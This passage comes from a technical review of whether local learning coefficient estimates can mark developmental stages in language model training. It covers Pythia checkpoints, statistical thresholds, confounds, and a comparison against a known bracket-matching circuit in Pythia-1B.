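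*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) tracked two kinds of attention head through the checkpoints of both OLMo 2 7B and Pythia-6.9B: heads that copy single tokens, and "concept" induction heads, which copy whole words or ideas. LLC curves for both models could show whether a bend occurs at the same stage of head formation in each. Because the two runs use different data and schedules, a match would be harder to attribute to a quirk of Pythia's training.

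## Deciding whether a bend in the curve is a stage

Suppose that someone runs the estimator on the early checkpoints of Pythia or OLMo and the curve bends. Calling the bend the boundary of a developmental stage means claiming that the network itself changed there, and that some behaviour or internal structure formed as it did. The following procedure tests both claims:

1. Choose the rule for finding boundaries before computing the curve.
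2. Name the behaviour that should change, the checkpoints where it should change, and the direction in which the estimate should move.
3. Give every estimate a standard error, using several chains and several samples of text.
4. Measure the loss, the size of the weights and the total curvature at the same checkpoints, and look for a bend in those too.
5. Rerun the checkpoints around the bend at other sampler settings.
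6. Repeat the measurement in runs with other random seeds.
7. If retraining is affordable, change the suspected cause and see whether the bend moves.

A bend that is larger than its error and persists when the settings change is a real feature of that training run. Runs with other seeds can show whether it is typical. Calling it a stage boundary is justified only if the named behaviour also changes.

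### Fixing the boundary rule

Hoogland and colleagues place boundaries where the smoothed LLC curve is flat. The estimates for the larger Pythia models rise smoothly from step 2,000 to step 90,000, so this rule would probably give no boundaries there. A researcher who then looked for changes in slope would be choosing a new rule to suit the curve, and almost any curve has some changes in slope.

Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, use a rule explicit enough to copy. For each point midway between two checkpoints, they compare the text the model generates at the L checkpoints before it with the text from the L checkpoints after it. Their main score measures how well an ideal classifier could tell the two apart, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly), and they count each local maximum as a transition. An LLC version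 could score each point by the difference between the average of the L estimates before it and the average of the L after it. A larger L makes the score less sensitive to a single odd checkpoint but more likely to miss brief changes. The rule assumes evenly spaced checkpoints, which Pythia has only from step 1,000 onward.

Different prompts gave different transition times during training, so the researcher should fix the text along with the rule. Arnold and colleagues also found that when they varied a number in the prompt, the output of every Pythia model they tested changed abruptly between 2020 and 2021, probably because Pythia's tokenizer represents numbers just below 2021 as one token and those from 2021 as two. A transition can therefore be sharp and repeatable without reflecting anything the model has learned.

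### How deep a dip has to be

A dip at a checkpoint can be measured as the average of the estimates at its two neighbours minus its own estimate. If all three estimates have an expected value of 200 and a standard error of 8, the dip has a variance of 8² × (¼ + ¼ + 1) = 96 and a standard error of 9.8. Chance alone then produces a dip deeper than 16 about one time in twenty. An estimate of 184 between two estimates of 200 would therefore be significant at about the 5% level if the researcher had named the middle checkpoint in advance.

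A dip that someone finds by looking along the whole curve has to be deeper, because every interior checkpoint gives chance another opportunity. Dividing the 5% false-alarm rate by the number of interior checkpoints gives these thresholds:

| Where the dip could have been | Depth required | Middle estimate, if both neighbours are 200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One checkpoint named in advance | 16 | 184 |
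| Any of the 18 interior checkpoints in the 20-checkpoint schedule | 27 | 173 |
| Any of the 152 interior checkpoints in a full Pythia run | 33 | 167 |

A true dip of 27 would pass the second threshold only half the time, and a dip must be about 35 deep to pass it 80% of the time. Running four times as many chains halves the standard error and therefore all of these depths.

Four chains per checkpoint give only a rough standard error. If the chains vary by about the same amount at every checkpoint, pooling their variance over all 20 checkpoints solves most of this problem, and the second threshold rises only from 27 to 28.

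Using the same batches at every checkpoint makes a dip easier to detect, because a difficult batch then shifts neighbouring estimates in the same direction. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the dip falls from 9.8 to 6.9. The simplest way to use this is to compute the dip separately for each sample of text and measure how much the dips vary.

This measure can show a dip where a rising curve bends but doesn't fall. For example, estimates of 180, 184 and 220 give a dip of 16, although the curve rises throughout. To claim that the estimate fell at a checkpoint named in advance, the researcher needs it to be at least 19 below the previous estimate. To claim a fall followed by a recovery, the researcher needs it to be at least 19 below both the previous and the next estimates. None of these thresholds accounts for bias from the sampler's settings, and running more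 chains would make the estimates more precise without removing that bias.

### A test on toy models of superposition

A forum post from 2026 reports a direct test of whether the LLC follows the formation of structure. Its author trained toy models of superposition, like the polygon network in which Chen and colleagues saw the estimated LLC rise at each drop in loss. The forum author instead looked for a jump in the effective rank of the weight matrix, from a plateau near 1.81 to 2.00.

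Only about a quarter of 20 seeds with identical settings showed this plateau and jump. In runs with a clean jump, the LLC estimate was consistently higher at the jump than at randomly chosen points in the same run. However, the individual features had emerged much earlier, at around step 700, and the higher estimates coincided with the later jump in rank. Someone who expected the LLC to mark the appearance of features would have predicted wrongly, but could easily have claimed success after seeing the curve.

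The author then varied the sparsity of the inputs. At a sparsity of 0.3, the network kept two features and went through no transition, but the LLC estimate drifted about three times as much over training as it did at the standard sparsity of 0.7. The author concludes that this falsifies the claim that drift in the LLC tracks circuit formation.

This is one author's test on a tiny network, and curvature may confound its comparison between sparsities. In this model, sparsity usually means the probability that an input is zero, so each input would be active 70% of the time at a sparsity of 0.3 and 30% of the time at 0.7. The loss has higher curvature along weights that handle more frequent inputs, by a factor of about 2.3 here. Since the estimate can grow in proportion to curvature at fixed sampler settings, this could account for much of the threefold difference. The figure of a quarter is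 also imprecise, because five seeds out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from 9% to 49%.

The experiment is still a useful counterexample because it suggests that an LLC estimate that responds to transitions can also change a great deal without one. If so, a large change in the estimate is weak evidence of a transition, especially if transitions are rare. The experiment can't show how often they occur in language models.

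### How far events move between seeds

The repeated Pythia runs give some idea of how much the timing of training events varies in real language models. Van der Wal and colleagues summarised each checkpoint by statistics of its weights, such as their overall size and the spread of their singular values. They then fitted a hidden Markov model that assigns each checkpoint to one of five states, so a run that passes through all of them in order has four transitions. The table gives the average training step of each transition and its spread across seeds.

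| Model | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14M | 5,000 ± 700 | 38,000 ± 3,500 | 72,000 ± 2,200 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
| 31M | 7,000 ± 700 | 42,000 ± 2,600 | 69,000 ± 2,100 | 104,000 ± 2,000 |
| 70M | 6,000 ± 600 | 28,000 ± 3,100 | 58,000 ± 3,300 | 94,000 ± 2,500 |
| 160M | 2,000 ± 0 | 18,000 ± 800 | 61,000 ± 1,500 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
| 410M, without seeds 3 and 4 | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 35,000 ± 24,100 | 73,000 ± 20,900 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

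(The paper's discussion places the two middle transitions between steps 1,000 and 10,000, which contradicts these figures.)

These transitions may not be abrupt, since a model with five states would also divide a smooth path into about five pieces. But they show how much the timing of the same feature can vary between runs. At 160M, a transition's timing estimated from a single run should be accurate to within about 3,000 steps. At 410M, the second transition would typically differ by about 34,000 steps between two runs, even excluding the two seeds that had loss spikes. Van der Wal and colleagues do not explain this variability.

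The spread in the timing of the first 410M transition is larger than its average, which suggests that a few runs were very late. Six runs changing state at step 5,000 and two at step 57,000 would give almost exactly these figures. A researcher with only one run could easily have one of the late ones. The 410M model has advantages for a first LLC curve, but 160M is the better size for testing whether a boundary recurs at the same step. Estimating the LLC at three checkpoints in all ten 160M runs would take about five GPU-hours.

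If the dates vary, averaging the LLC curves over seeds will smooth away a brief dip. It is better to date the bend and the behaviour separately in each run and check whether runs with a later bend also show the behaviour later. With eight stable 410M runs, the correlation between the two dates would have to exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level. This test is stronger than matching dates within one run, because a shared trend over training steps can't produce a correlation across runs.

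Comparing seeds works less well for early events. Van der Wal and colleagues point out that the early transitions may occur too consistently across seeds to reveal anything about their connection with circuits, and that it may be necessary to intervene in training. If every run forms induction heads at about the same step, comparing runs can't separate their formation from anything else that happens then.

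The variation between seeds also depends on the text. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-token predictions of five PolyPythias runs at each size. By the end of training, the runs made similar predictions for frequent tokens and function words, but their predictions for infrequent tokens differed more than before training began. An LLC curve estimated on text full of rare words may therefore vary more between seeds than one estimated on ordinary prose.

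### Other causes of a bend

| Cause | Where it could appear in Pythia | How to recognise it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning-rate schedule | Around step 1,430, when warm-up ends | The bend moves when a retrained run has a longer or shorter warm-up |
| Changing size of the weights | At any step | The norm of the weights bends too, and the LLC bend changes when the allowed movement scales with weight size |
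| Restart | Step 35,000 of the original 410M run | The bend is at the join in the training log and is missing from other seeds |
| Instability | 410M seeds 3 and 4 | The loss spikes, and the weight statistics go back to an earlier state |
| Late decline of small models | After about step 50,000 at 70M | The loss rises as the LLC estimate falls |

The learning rate is the hardest of these to rule out because every seed has the same schedule, so a bend it caused would appear at the same step in all ten runs. The schedule also seems to affect other measurements. Van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers on each checkpoint's internal vectors to predict linguistic properties, and measured how much the classifiers changed from one checkpoint to the next. The changes roughly followed the learning rate, peaking near step 2,000 and then declining.

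Retraining with a different warm-up would be the clearest test of whether the learning rate caused a dip in the curve. Another test, which needs less compute, is to replace the sampler's loss with the divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions. A high learning rate can keep the weights from settling into a nearby minimum, and a dip caused this way should disappear when the sampler uses the divergence. If the dip remains, the learning rate could still have caused it by changing the curvature.

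The overall norm of the weights can fall during training, as it does in the stable 410M runs at the third transition, around step 73,000 on average. If the localisation strength is fixed, such a change can by itself put a bend in the estimate's curve.

The restart at 410M left a join in the original run's log at step 35,000. The second transition in the table also averages 35,000 steps. Its spread across seeds is 24,100 steps, so the match means little, but in a single run it could look like strong evidence for either explanation.

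In the two unstable 410M runs, the weights enter the third state too early and never make the usual transition to the fourth. Their singular values first become more spread out and then abruptly less so, and performance falls sharply. The weight statistics start to differ from those of the stable runs long before accuracy drops, so normal loss and benchmark scores near a bend don't rule out instability.

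Wang and colleagues report that the 70M model's smoothed training loss reaches its minimum near step 50,000 and then rises. Fehlauer and colleagues describe Pythia's loss as falling throughout training, but late in the run they used only steps 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 and a sample of 4,662 tokens, so they could have missed a small rise. Anyone who finds a late fall in the 70M estimate should check the full log.

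Arithmetic can also rule out the loss as the cause of a dip. If the sampler's draws have the same loss at every checkpoint, a dip of 27 at nβ = 30 requires the middle checkpoint's loss to be 0.9 nats higher than its neighbours', which would be obvious in the loss curve. Early rises are harder to interpret because the loss falls quickly at the start of training, which can raise the estimate in the same way.

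### Transitions that other measures report

The timing of a bend can be compared with changes in several other measurements on the same checkpoints. The earliest of these changes is a collapse of the internal vectors. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) measured how similar the last-layer vectors are across token positions in four Pythia models. The average cosine similarity started between 0.4 and 0.65 and exceeded 0.9 within a few training steps. OLMo 2 7B shows a similar pattern.

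Fehlauer and colleagues' comparison of seeds gives three boundaries. Until about step 16, all runs give every token nearly the same probability. From then to about step 256, their predictions become more alike as they approach the unigram distribution, which gives each token its overall frequency regardless of context. The runs then start to use context and diverge from one another until about step 2,000, after which the larger models slowly become more alike again. At this last boundary, the models also get better at using earlier text, which is a sign of induction heads. The boundary is approximate because the neighbouring checkpoints are at steps 1,000 and 4,000. Fehlauer and colleagues also warn that the warm-up may distort the early phases.

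In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked how well documents can be told apart by their internal vectors in Pythia-1.4B, and how many directions the vectors vary in within a document. Between steps 256 and 512, the share of deep-layer states in the region typical of trained models jumps from almost zero to a large majority. The timing fits with when the models start to use context. Pythia has no checkpoint between these two steps, so the change may be less sudden than it looks.

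| Measure | Models | What changes | Steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity of vectors across positions | Pythia 14M, 1B, 1.4B, 2.8B | Vectors collapse towards one direction | First few |
| Agreement between seeds | Pythia 14M to 410M | Runs converge, diverge, then slowly reconverge | About 16, 256 and 2,000 |
| Geometry within and between documents | Pythia-1.4B | Deep layers enter the region of trained models | 256 to 512 |
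| Effective rank of representations | Pythia and OLMo 2 | Collapse gives way to expansion, then compression | First change near the end of warm-up |
| Similarity to the final representations | Pythia-2.8B | Most layers gradually settle | By about 28,600 |
| Direction of weight updates | Pythia-70M | Patterns in the attention weights shift | About 20,000, 50,000 and 75,000 |

The effective-rank result comes from *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*. The models' predictions come to match the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data during the expansion, and accuracy on factual questions rises sharply during the later compression. The paper also reproduces all three phases in a simple linear model with fewer internal dimensions than tokens, trained on tokens of unequal frequency. A phase in this measure therefore doesn't require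 a circuit to form.

The order of events may carry over from one model family to another, but neither the step nor the token count does. Chang, Tu and Bergen, in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained five models of GPT-2's size and found that their predictions most resembled unigram frequencies near step 1,000, then bigram, trigram, 4-gram and 5-gram frequencies in turn. Their batches were much smaller than Pythia's, so step 1,000 came after only 33 million tokens. Pythia reaches its unigram phase at about step 256, after 537 million tokens. One of the five runs also had a brief rise in loss near step 500,000, which caused a dip in the similarity between runs. An LLC curve from that run alone might also have dipped there.

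After step 2,000, the gradual changes in agreement between seeds and in similarity to the final representations are consistent with the smooth LLC curves of the larger models. Diehl Martinez and colleagues found that earlier layers settle first at every model size, so a whole-model estimate could also average over changes at different times in different layers. The effective rank, however, grows and then declines, and the whole-model LLC curves show no matching reversal.

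With so many dates to choose from, matching a bend to one of them after seeing the bend is poor evidence. For Pythia-70M alone, the weight statistics and the update directions give seven dates between steps 6,000 and 94,000. A bend placed at random in the run would fall within 5,000 steps of at least one of them 46% of the time. Wang and colleagues caution that their own matches in time aren't evidence of mechanism, and that their readings depend on checkpoint spacing.

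Writing down a prediction in advance avoids this problem. For the retrained Pythia-160M with a checkpoint every 50 steps, one prediction could be that the estimate on ordinary text bends between steps 250 and 500, as the model's predictions move away from unigram frequencies. Another could be that the estimate on random sequences that repeat bends as the model begins to benefit from distant context. Fehlauer and colleagues measure that benefit as the improvement in predicting a text's 500th token when the model sees the previous 400 tokens instead of the previous 50. If the only bend were at step 1,430, both predictions would have failed, and the warm-up would be the first explanation to test.

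## Testing component estimates against a known circuit in Pythia-1B

A bend in an LLC curve can coincide with a new behaviour without showing which part of the network changed. Testing that requires a network where methods other than the LLC have already identified the components that produce the behaviour. Otherwise the argument is circular, because a role inferred from a component's LLC curve will always fit the curve. A refined LLC restricts the measurement to one component's parameters, to one kind of data, or to both, so researchers can compare a component's refined LLC with its known role. Ji and colleagues were the first to make this kind of comparison in a pretrained language model, using a circuit in Pythia-1B that completes strings of brackets.

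### The bracket task

In a correctly nested string such as ( [ ] ), each closing bracket matches the most recent opening bracket that is still open. A program can track the open brackets with a stack. It puts each opening bracket on top of the stack and removes the top one whenever a bracket closes, so the type on top always determines the correct closing bracket. Quantities in this program, such as the nesting depth and the distance back to the last open bracket, have exact values at every position. Researchers can look for those values inside the network and test whether its predictions depend on them.

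The main test strings have four types of bracket and up to 16 levels of nesting. At the last checkpoint, Pythia-1B's top prediction is correct at 59.5% of the positions where a closing bracket comes next. Most of its errors (77%) are opening brackets, which would be legal at 89% of these positions. Among the four closing brackets alone, the model ranks the right one first 86.0% of the time.

A linear probe can recover a quantity that the network hasn't learned. On strings with two types of bracket, a probe on layer 2 predicts the nesting depth with an R² of 0.864 before the network is trained. The network does have to learn the distance to the last open bracket, and the R² for predicting it rises from 0.034 to 0.684 over the training run. Neither result shows that the model uses the quantity, so Ji and colleagues relied on interventions.

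### A circuit of 26 components

Their main metric is the contrast, the gap between the model's scores for the correct closing bracket and for a randomly chosen wrong one. They first set the output of each of the 144 heads and MLPs to zero, one at a time. Then, starting from an ablated model, they restored components one by one until it recovered 80% of the original contrast. To assign roles, they used attention patterns, probes, each component's direct effect on the output, and replacements along single paths between components. This gave 26 components in five stages (layers and heads are numbered from zero).

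| Stage | Components | Role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encode the token | MLP and all eight heads of layer 0 | Represent the bracket's type and whether it opens or closes |
| Update the stack | MLPs of layers 1 to 5, head 1 of layer 1, heads 1 and 5 of layer 2 | Record which brackets are open and in what order |
| Read the required type | Heads 2, 4 and 5 of layer 7, head 4 of layer 9, head 1 of layer 14 | Retrieve the type of the last open bracket |
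| Map the type to an answer | MLP of layer 11 | Raise the score of the matching closing bracket |
| Shape the prediction | MLPs of layers 13 to 15 | Adjust the final scores, partly against the correct answer |

To test the second stage, Ji and colleagues used one set of strings to fit a subspace of 24 directions that represents the contents of the stack. For each of six stack positions, one direction represents whether the position is occupied and three represent the type of bracket there. Removing this subspace from the outputs of the eight stack-updating components lowered accuracy on 384 new strings from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random subspaces of the same size left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%, so the drop isn't just general damage from deleting 24 directions.

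A similar test took 15 components that write evidence for the answer and removed from them the three directions that distinguish the four closing brackets. Accuracy fell to 39.3%, while random removals left it above 60%.

The circuit still does not fully explain how the model does the task. When Ji and colleagues kept only the directions for tokens, stack contents, positions and answers, the model retained 76.3% of its contrast on new strings. Adding 64 more directions per component raised this to 91.9%, so some of the computation uses unnamed directions.

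They also ran these removals only at the last checkpoint, and components change roles during training. On the two-type task, removing head 4 of layer 7 lowers the contrast by 0.28 at step 1,000 but raises it by 0.24 at step 32,000. Head 2 of the same layer has almost no effect at step 1,000 but is the most useful of the three layer-7 circuit heads at the end of training. The restoring procedure needs 24 components at step 1,000 and 13 at step 143,000. The 26 components are therefore the circuit of the trained model, and some of them may have done something else earlier.

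Some circuit components also work against the correct answer. Removing the answer directions from any one of the last three MLPs raises accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points. An LLC can't be negative, so it can't match an effect that can be positive or negative. To compare ablations with geometry, Ji and colleagues measure how far each ablation moves the model's predictions, whether they get better or worse. They measure this with the same divergence they use as the sampler's loss.

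### The Fisher part and the quartic part

Each estimate varies one component's parameters and keeps the rest of the network fixed, which makes it a refined LLC estimate. Ji and colleagues covered all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints, or 22,176 combinations. For each combination, they moved the component's weights in 64 random directions by about a tenth of the weights' typical size. In 97.9% of combinations, every displacement kept the predictions within the limits they had set, whereas the usual SGLD chains never stay within those limits.

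Draws this close to the checkpoint make it possible to split an estimate into two parts. Take a component with one parameter, whose loss at distance u from the checkpoint is

K(u) = ½u² + cu⁴.

If the draws have standard deviation r, then u² averages r² and u⁴ averages 3r⁴. The estimate is nβ times the average loss, or

½nβr² + 3c nβr⁴,

provided nβ is low enough that the loss barely affects where the draws fall. The first term is the Fisher part, which depends only on the curvature at the checkpoint. The second is the quartic part, which is positive if the loss rises faster than a parabola and negative if it levels off.

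With c = 1, the quartic part adds 6% to the Fisher part at r = 0.1 and 96% at r = 0.4. The true λ is ½ for any c. Two components with the same λ and curvature can therefore have very different estimates if the draws go far enough.

With millions of parameters, the Fisher trace replaces the single curvature, and an average over directions replaces 3c. Cubic terms cancel because a displacement and its opposite are equally likely. Ji and colleagues isolate the quartic part by subtracting four times the average loss at r/2 from the average loss at r. This cancels the Fisher part exactly and leaves three-quarters of the quartic part.

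Among the 33 components measured at several distances, the loss differed from its quadratic approximation by a median of 0.65% when the draws moved weights by a tenth of their typical size, and by 9.8% when they moved weights by four-tenths. An estimate that stays where the predictions hold therefore depends almost entirely on the Fisher information. Singular learning theory can still add something, because different inverse temperatures give different summaries of the Fisher information.

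A second one-parameter example shows how these summaries relate to ablation. Suppose the model predicts a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean sθ, where θ is the component's only parameter and equals 1 at the checkpoint. The number s sets how strongly the component affects the output. Moving θ away from 1 raises the loss by ½s²(θ − 1)², so ablating the component, which sets θ to 0, raises it by ½s².

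| Quantity | What it measures | s = 0.1 | s = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ablation effect | Divergence after setting the output to zero | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Fisher trace | Total curvature over the component's parameters | 0.01 | 1 |
| Gain Fisher | Curvature when the whole output grows or shrinks by a small factor | 0.01 | 1 |
| Large-temperature count | About half the number of directions with curvature above 10⁻⁶ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
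| True λ | Half the number of constrained directions | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Despite its name, the large-temperature count uses a large *inverse* temperature, with nβ/γ = 10⁶ in units of typical weight size. When s grows tenfold, the ablation effect and the curvature both grow a hundredfold. The count and λ don't change, because the data already constrained this direction when s was small, so even a perfect LLC measurement would not detect the growth of such a component.

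### Agreement at the last checkpoint

At step 143,000, Ji and colleagues sampled all 144 components with an accept-or-reject sampler, and every estimate passed their convergence checks. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the ablation effects. If the two measures are roughly jointly normal, the component with the higher estimate in a pair also has the larger ablation effect about 73% of the time. The correlation was 0.51 among the heads and 0.80 among the MLPs, so the overall correlation isn't just due to a difference between the two types.

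These estimates used an nβ/γ of 10, the mild setting at which they closely follow the Fisher trace. The 0.64 is therefore good evidence that components with more curvature matter more to the task, but not evidence about how many directions the data constrain.

On brackets in natural text, the correlation between the component estimates and ablation fell to 0.16, so the estimates ordered pairs of components barely better than chance. Among the heads, the correlation was −0.18. Removing the stack directions still lowers accuracy on these brackets from 83.6% to 58.2%, so the model uses at least part of the circuit there, but it may also use another mechanism, which could explain the weaker correlation. The natural sample is also small, with 177 closing brackets compared with 5,493 in the synthetic one.

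When Ji and colleagues reduced each component's output by only 1% instead of ablating it fully, the natural-text correlation was still just 0.19, so the severity of full ablation doesn't explain the weak correlation either. Both interventions push a component's output in one particular direction, whereas the estimate averages over all the directions in which its parameters can move. The interventions and the estimate can therefore rank components differently even for tiny changes.

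The units used for the weights matter more. The main estimates move each weight in proportion to the typical size of the weights in its matrix. When Ji and colleagues instead gave every weight the same absolute amount of noise, the correlation rose from 0.64 to 0.861 on the synthetic brackets and from 0.16 to 0.561 on natural text. This is encouraging for the standard estimator, which also treats all weights alike, though this version also used much smaller displacements. The true λ doesn't depend on these choices, but at the temperatures used, they can affect whether an estimate agrees with ablation.

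### Agreement across training

Detecting stages requires a component's estimate to change at the same time as its causal effect. For each component, Ji and colleagues computed the rank correlation between changes in the Fisher trace and changes in the ablation effect from one checkpoint to the next, controlling for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The table gives the median correlation over components. For every row except the first, they also controlled for the Fisher trace, so those correlations show what each measure adds to it.

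| Measure | All 144 components | 26 in the circuit | 118 others | With the typical component's ablation effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| Large-temperature count | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Quartic part | −0.07 | 0.02 | −0.09 | not given |

The correlation for the Fisher trace was positive in 97% of components. Ji and colleagues measured 33 components again on new strings, and the median correlation for those 33 was 0.55 both times. The relationship is therefore real and repeatable within this training run.

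However, much of this association is shared across the whole model. The last column pairs each component's geometry with the median ablation effect across all components. For the Fisher trace this gives 0.50, almost the same as pairing the component with its own ablation effect. A jump in one component's Fisher trace therefore indicates a rise in the median ablation effect about as well as it indicates a rise in that component's own effect.

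The comparison with the median somewhat overstates the shared trend, because a median over 144 components is less noisy than any one of them. Comparing with the ablation effect of another component chosen at random is fairer, and gives 0.26. A component's own ablation effect scores higher than the median of these mismatched pairings in 82% of cases. So there is a component-specific signal, but a single curve is best read after subtracting the trend it shares with the others.

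The 0.51 is also weak evidence about periods when mechanisms form quickly, because it mostly describes how components drift over the long later part of training. Ji and colleagues used six checkpoints to choose their settings and computed the statistics on the other 148, of which 138 come after step 2,000. Step 2,000 is itself one of the six, so no interval isolates the change between steps 1,000 and 2,000, when Pythia's induction heads form.

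### Changes that start elsewhere in the network

A component's Fisher trace can change while its own weights stay the same, because it also depends on the earlier layers, which supply the component's input, and on the later layers, which determine how much its output affects the predictions.

Ji and colleagues separated these influences by combining parts of two checkpoints, usually 6,000 steps apart. They split the network into the component, the layers before it and the rest, and took each group from either the earlier or the later checkpoint, which gives eight models. They then divided the total change among the three groups by averaging each group's effect over the possible orders of swapping them. Later parts of the network accounted for 44% of the changes, earlier layers for 35% and the component's own weights for 21%.

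Late in training, the Fisher trace rose in most components, and changes to the layers before each component accounted for the entire rise. Changes to the component's own weights would by themselves have lowered its trace. The exact shares are somewhat uncertain because the hybrids are mismatched networks whose loss differs from the originals' by up to 0.2 nats. Still, a rise in a component's refined LLC doesn't show that the component itself learned something. To check, a researcher could first put the component's later weights into the earlier checkpoint and see whether the estimate still rises.

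### A growing component with a flat count

The large-temperature count comes closest to what the LLC is supposed to measure, and it is more specific to each component than the Fisher trace. It has a correlation of 0.40 with a component's own ablation effect, compared with 0.13 with the typical component's. But nearly all of the 0.40 correlation comes from components outside the circuit, and inside the circuit it is only 0.09. The mix of heads and MLPs doesn't explain this gap, since the correlation is also lower inside the circuit than outside for heads alone (0.10 and 0.48) and for MLPs alone (0.08 and 0.26).

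Ji and colleagues explain this in the same way as in the example with s. A circuit component's effect grows because its output gets stronger along directions that the data already constrain. This raises the curvature in those directions and the Fisher trace, but the directions contribute the same amount to the total as before. Outside the circuit, changes in a component's effect apparently coincide more often with directions crossing the cutoff.

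The correlations fit this explanation but don't establish it. A direct test would compare a circuit component's curvatures before and after its ablation effect grows. If the explanation is right, the largest curvatures should rise while the number above the cutoff stays about the same. If that number also rises, the low correlation must have another cause, such as circuit components changing roles.

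This weakens the case for using LLC curves as stage detectors, because researchers most want to follow the components in a forming circuit, and for those components the count adds almost no information beyond the Fisher trace. The count could still detect when a component first becomes constrained, as it would in the example if s started at exactly zero. The comparison includes too few early checkpoints to support this or rule it out.

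The gain Fisher and the ablation effect have a correlation of 0.97, which mostly shows that small and full ablations agree. Ablation shrinks a component's output to zero, while the gain Fisher measures the effect of shrinking or growing it slightly. On an exactly quadratic loss, the ablation effect would be half the gain Fisher. The gain Fisher is the curvature along a single parameter direction, and after controlling for it, the Fisher trace has a correlation of only 0.07 with ablation, so little of the trace matters here.

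Anyone who only wants to know a component's effect on the predictions can ablate it and run the test strings through the model once, without estimating the LLC.

### Components that share a job

Ablating one component at a time can miss a role that several components share, because the others compensate. The eight heads of layer 0 are an extreme case at step 32,000. Removing them all at once lowers the contrast by 2.80, but the effects of removing them one at a time add up to only 0.08. By the end of training, the two figures are 1.56 and 1.33.

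Geometric measurements of single components, like single ablations, do not reveal the components' shared role. Changes in the sum of the eight Fisher traces correlate at 0.71 with changes in the sum of the individual ablation effects, but at 0.03 with changes in the effect of removing all eight components.

Varying the heads together reveals some overlap. If two parameters affect the loss only through their sum, each has an LLC of ½ on its own, and so does the pair. On a quadratic loss, the estimate for a group cannot exceed the sum of the estimates for its members, and it falls below that sum when the members constrain the same directions. For the eight heads at the last checkpoint, the joint estimate is 3.90 and the sum is 4.14. This 5.8% difference is well outside the sampling error, but it is small and indicates little about how much the heads' roles overlapped earlier in training.

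Ji and colleagues also measured how one component's strength changes the network's response to another. They compared this measure with the part of the effect of ablating both components that the single ablation effects don't explain. The median correlation over training was about 0.15 for 43 pairs in the circuit and about 0.05 for 43 control pairs. The circuit result held on three new sets of strings, but the correlation is too weak to identify which pairs interact.

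### The wide sampler and the distance to the last open bracket

The most surprising result is that the SGLD estimates correlate more strongly than any local measure with the accuracy of a probe for the distance to the last open bracket, even though the SGLD draws move far enough to ruin the model's predictions. After controlling for loss, weight size and training step, the estimates have a median correlation of 0.46 with probe accuracy over training. The median correlations for the local measures are −0.23 for the Fisher trace, 0.13 for the gain Fisher, 0.09 for the count and 0.06 for the quartic part.

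So the estimator with the weakest theoretical justification is the only one that follows something the model is known to learn. Wide draws may respond to structure that is invisible near the checkpoint. The quartic part gives this some support, since its correlation with the SGLD estimate is 0.50, compared with −0.07 for the Fisher trace. But the quartic part doesn't follow the probe, so it can't be the link between the SGLD estimate and the probe.

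The timing is a stronger reason for doubt. Between adjacent checkpoints, changes in the SGLD estimate and in the probe's accuracy have a correlation of only 0.02. On strings with four bracket types, the probe's R² rises from 0.226 at step 0 to 0.637 at step 2,000, and ends slightly lower, at 0.589. Since 138 of the 148 checkpoints come after step 2,000, the 0.46 mostly reflects two slow drifts after the model had learned the distance.

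The size of the weights follows the probe about as well. Its inverse has a correlation of 0.51 with the probe's accuracy after adjusting for the training trend and the loss, and controlling for weight size reduces the SGLD figure from 0.61 to 0.46. The remaining association might come from another slow change that the controls don't cover. All 144 components also share one probe curve, so the result can't connect the learned distance to any particular component.

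The wide sampler may also produce bends of its own. The quartic part is largest relative to the Fisher part between steps 128 and 512 and then declines, and it follows nearly the same course in every component (the median correlation between two components is 0.93). An SGLD curve could bend in this period because the loss changed shape far from the checkpoint, even if the curvature at the checkpoint stayed the same. Pythia also starts to use context at about this time, so it would be easy to mistake the bend for a sign of that change.

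### How far the result extends

Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their study is limited to one model, one synthetic task, one batch of inputs and one fixed set of units. The choice of units affects the curves over training as well as the final ranking. For the seven components measured on both the absolute and the relative scale, the median rank correlation between the two sets of Fisher trace curves was only 0.60.

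The bracket task is also an unusual choice for studying stages, because Pythia-1B learns it gradually and only in part. Its algorithm is known, which is an advantage, but a skill that appears suddenly would be a better test of whether the estimates mark a boundary between stages. One candidate is induction on repeated random tokens, which could be tested with dense checkpoints between steps 500 and 2,000 and ablations of the heads that do the copying.

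The test is also limited to one training run, because PolyPythias has no extra seeds at 1B. Checking whether other runs show the same pattern of shared and specific changes would require a smaller model, such as Pythia-410M. It would also require identifying the circuit again, because the heads involved and the order in which they appear may differ between seeds.

### Susceptibilities

The same sampling can also connect components to particular kinds of text. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) defines a component's susceptibility to a token in its context as minus the covariance, across the draws, between two quantities. The first is how much the average loss rises when that component's parameters move, and the second is how far the loss on the token lies above the average loss.

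Suppose four draws raise the average loss by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the chosen token's loss exceeds the average by 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The LLC estimate uses only the mean rise, 0.25, multiplied by nβ. The susceptibility is minus the covariance between the two sets of numbers, or −0.025. The negative sign means that if this token were slightly more common in the training data, the posterior over the component's parameters would be more concentrated. A token whose loss varied independently of the component would have a susceptibility of zero.

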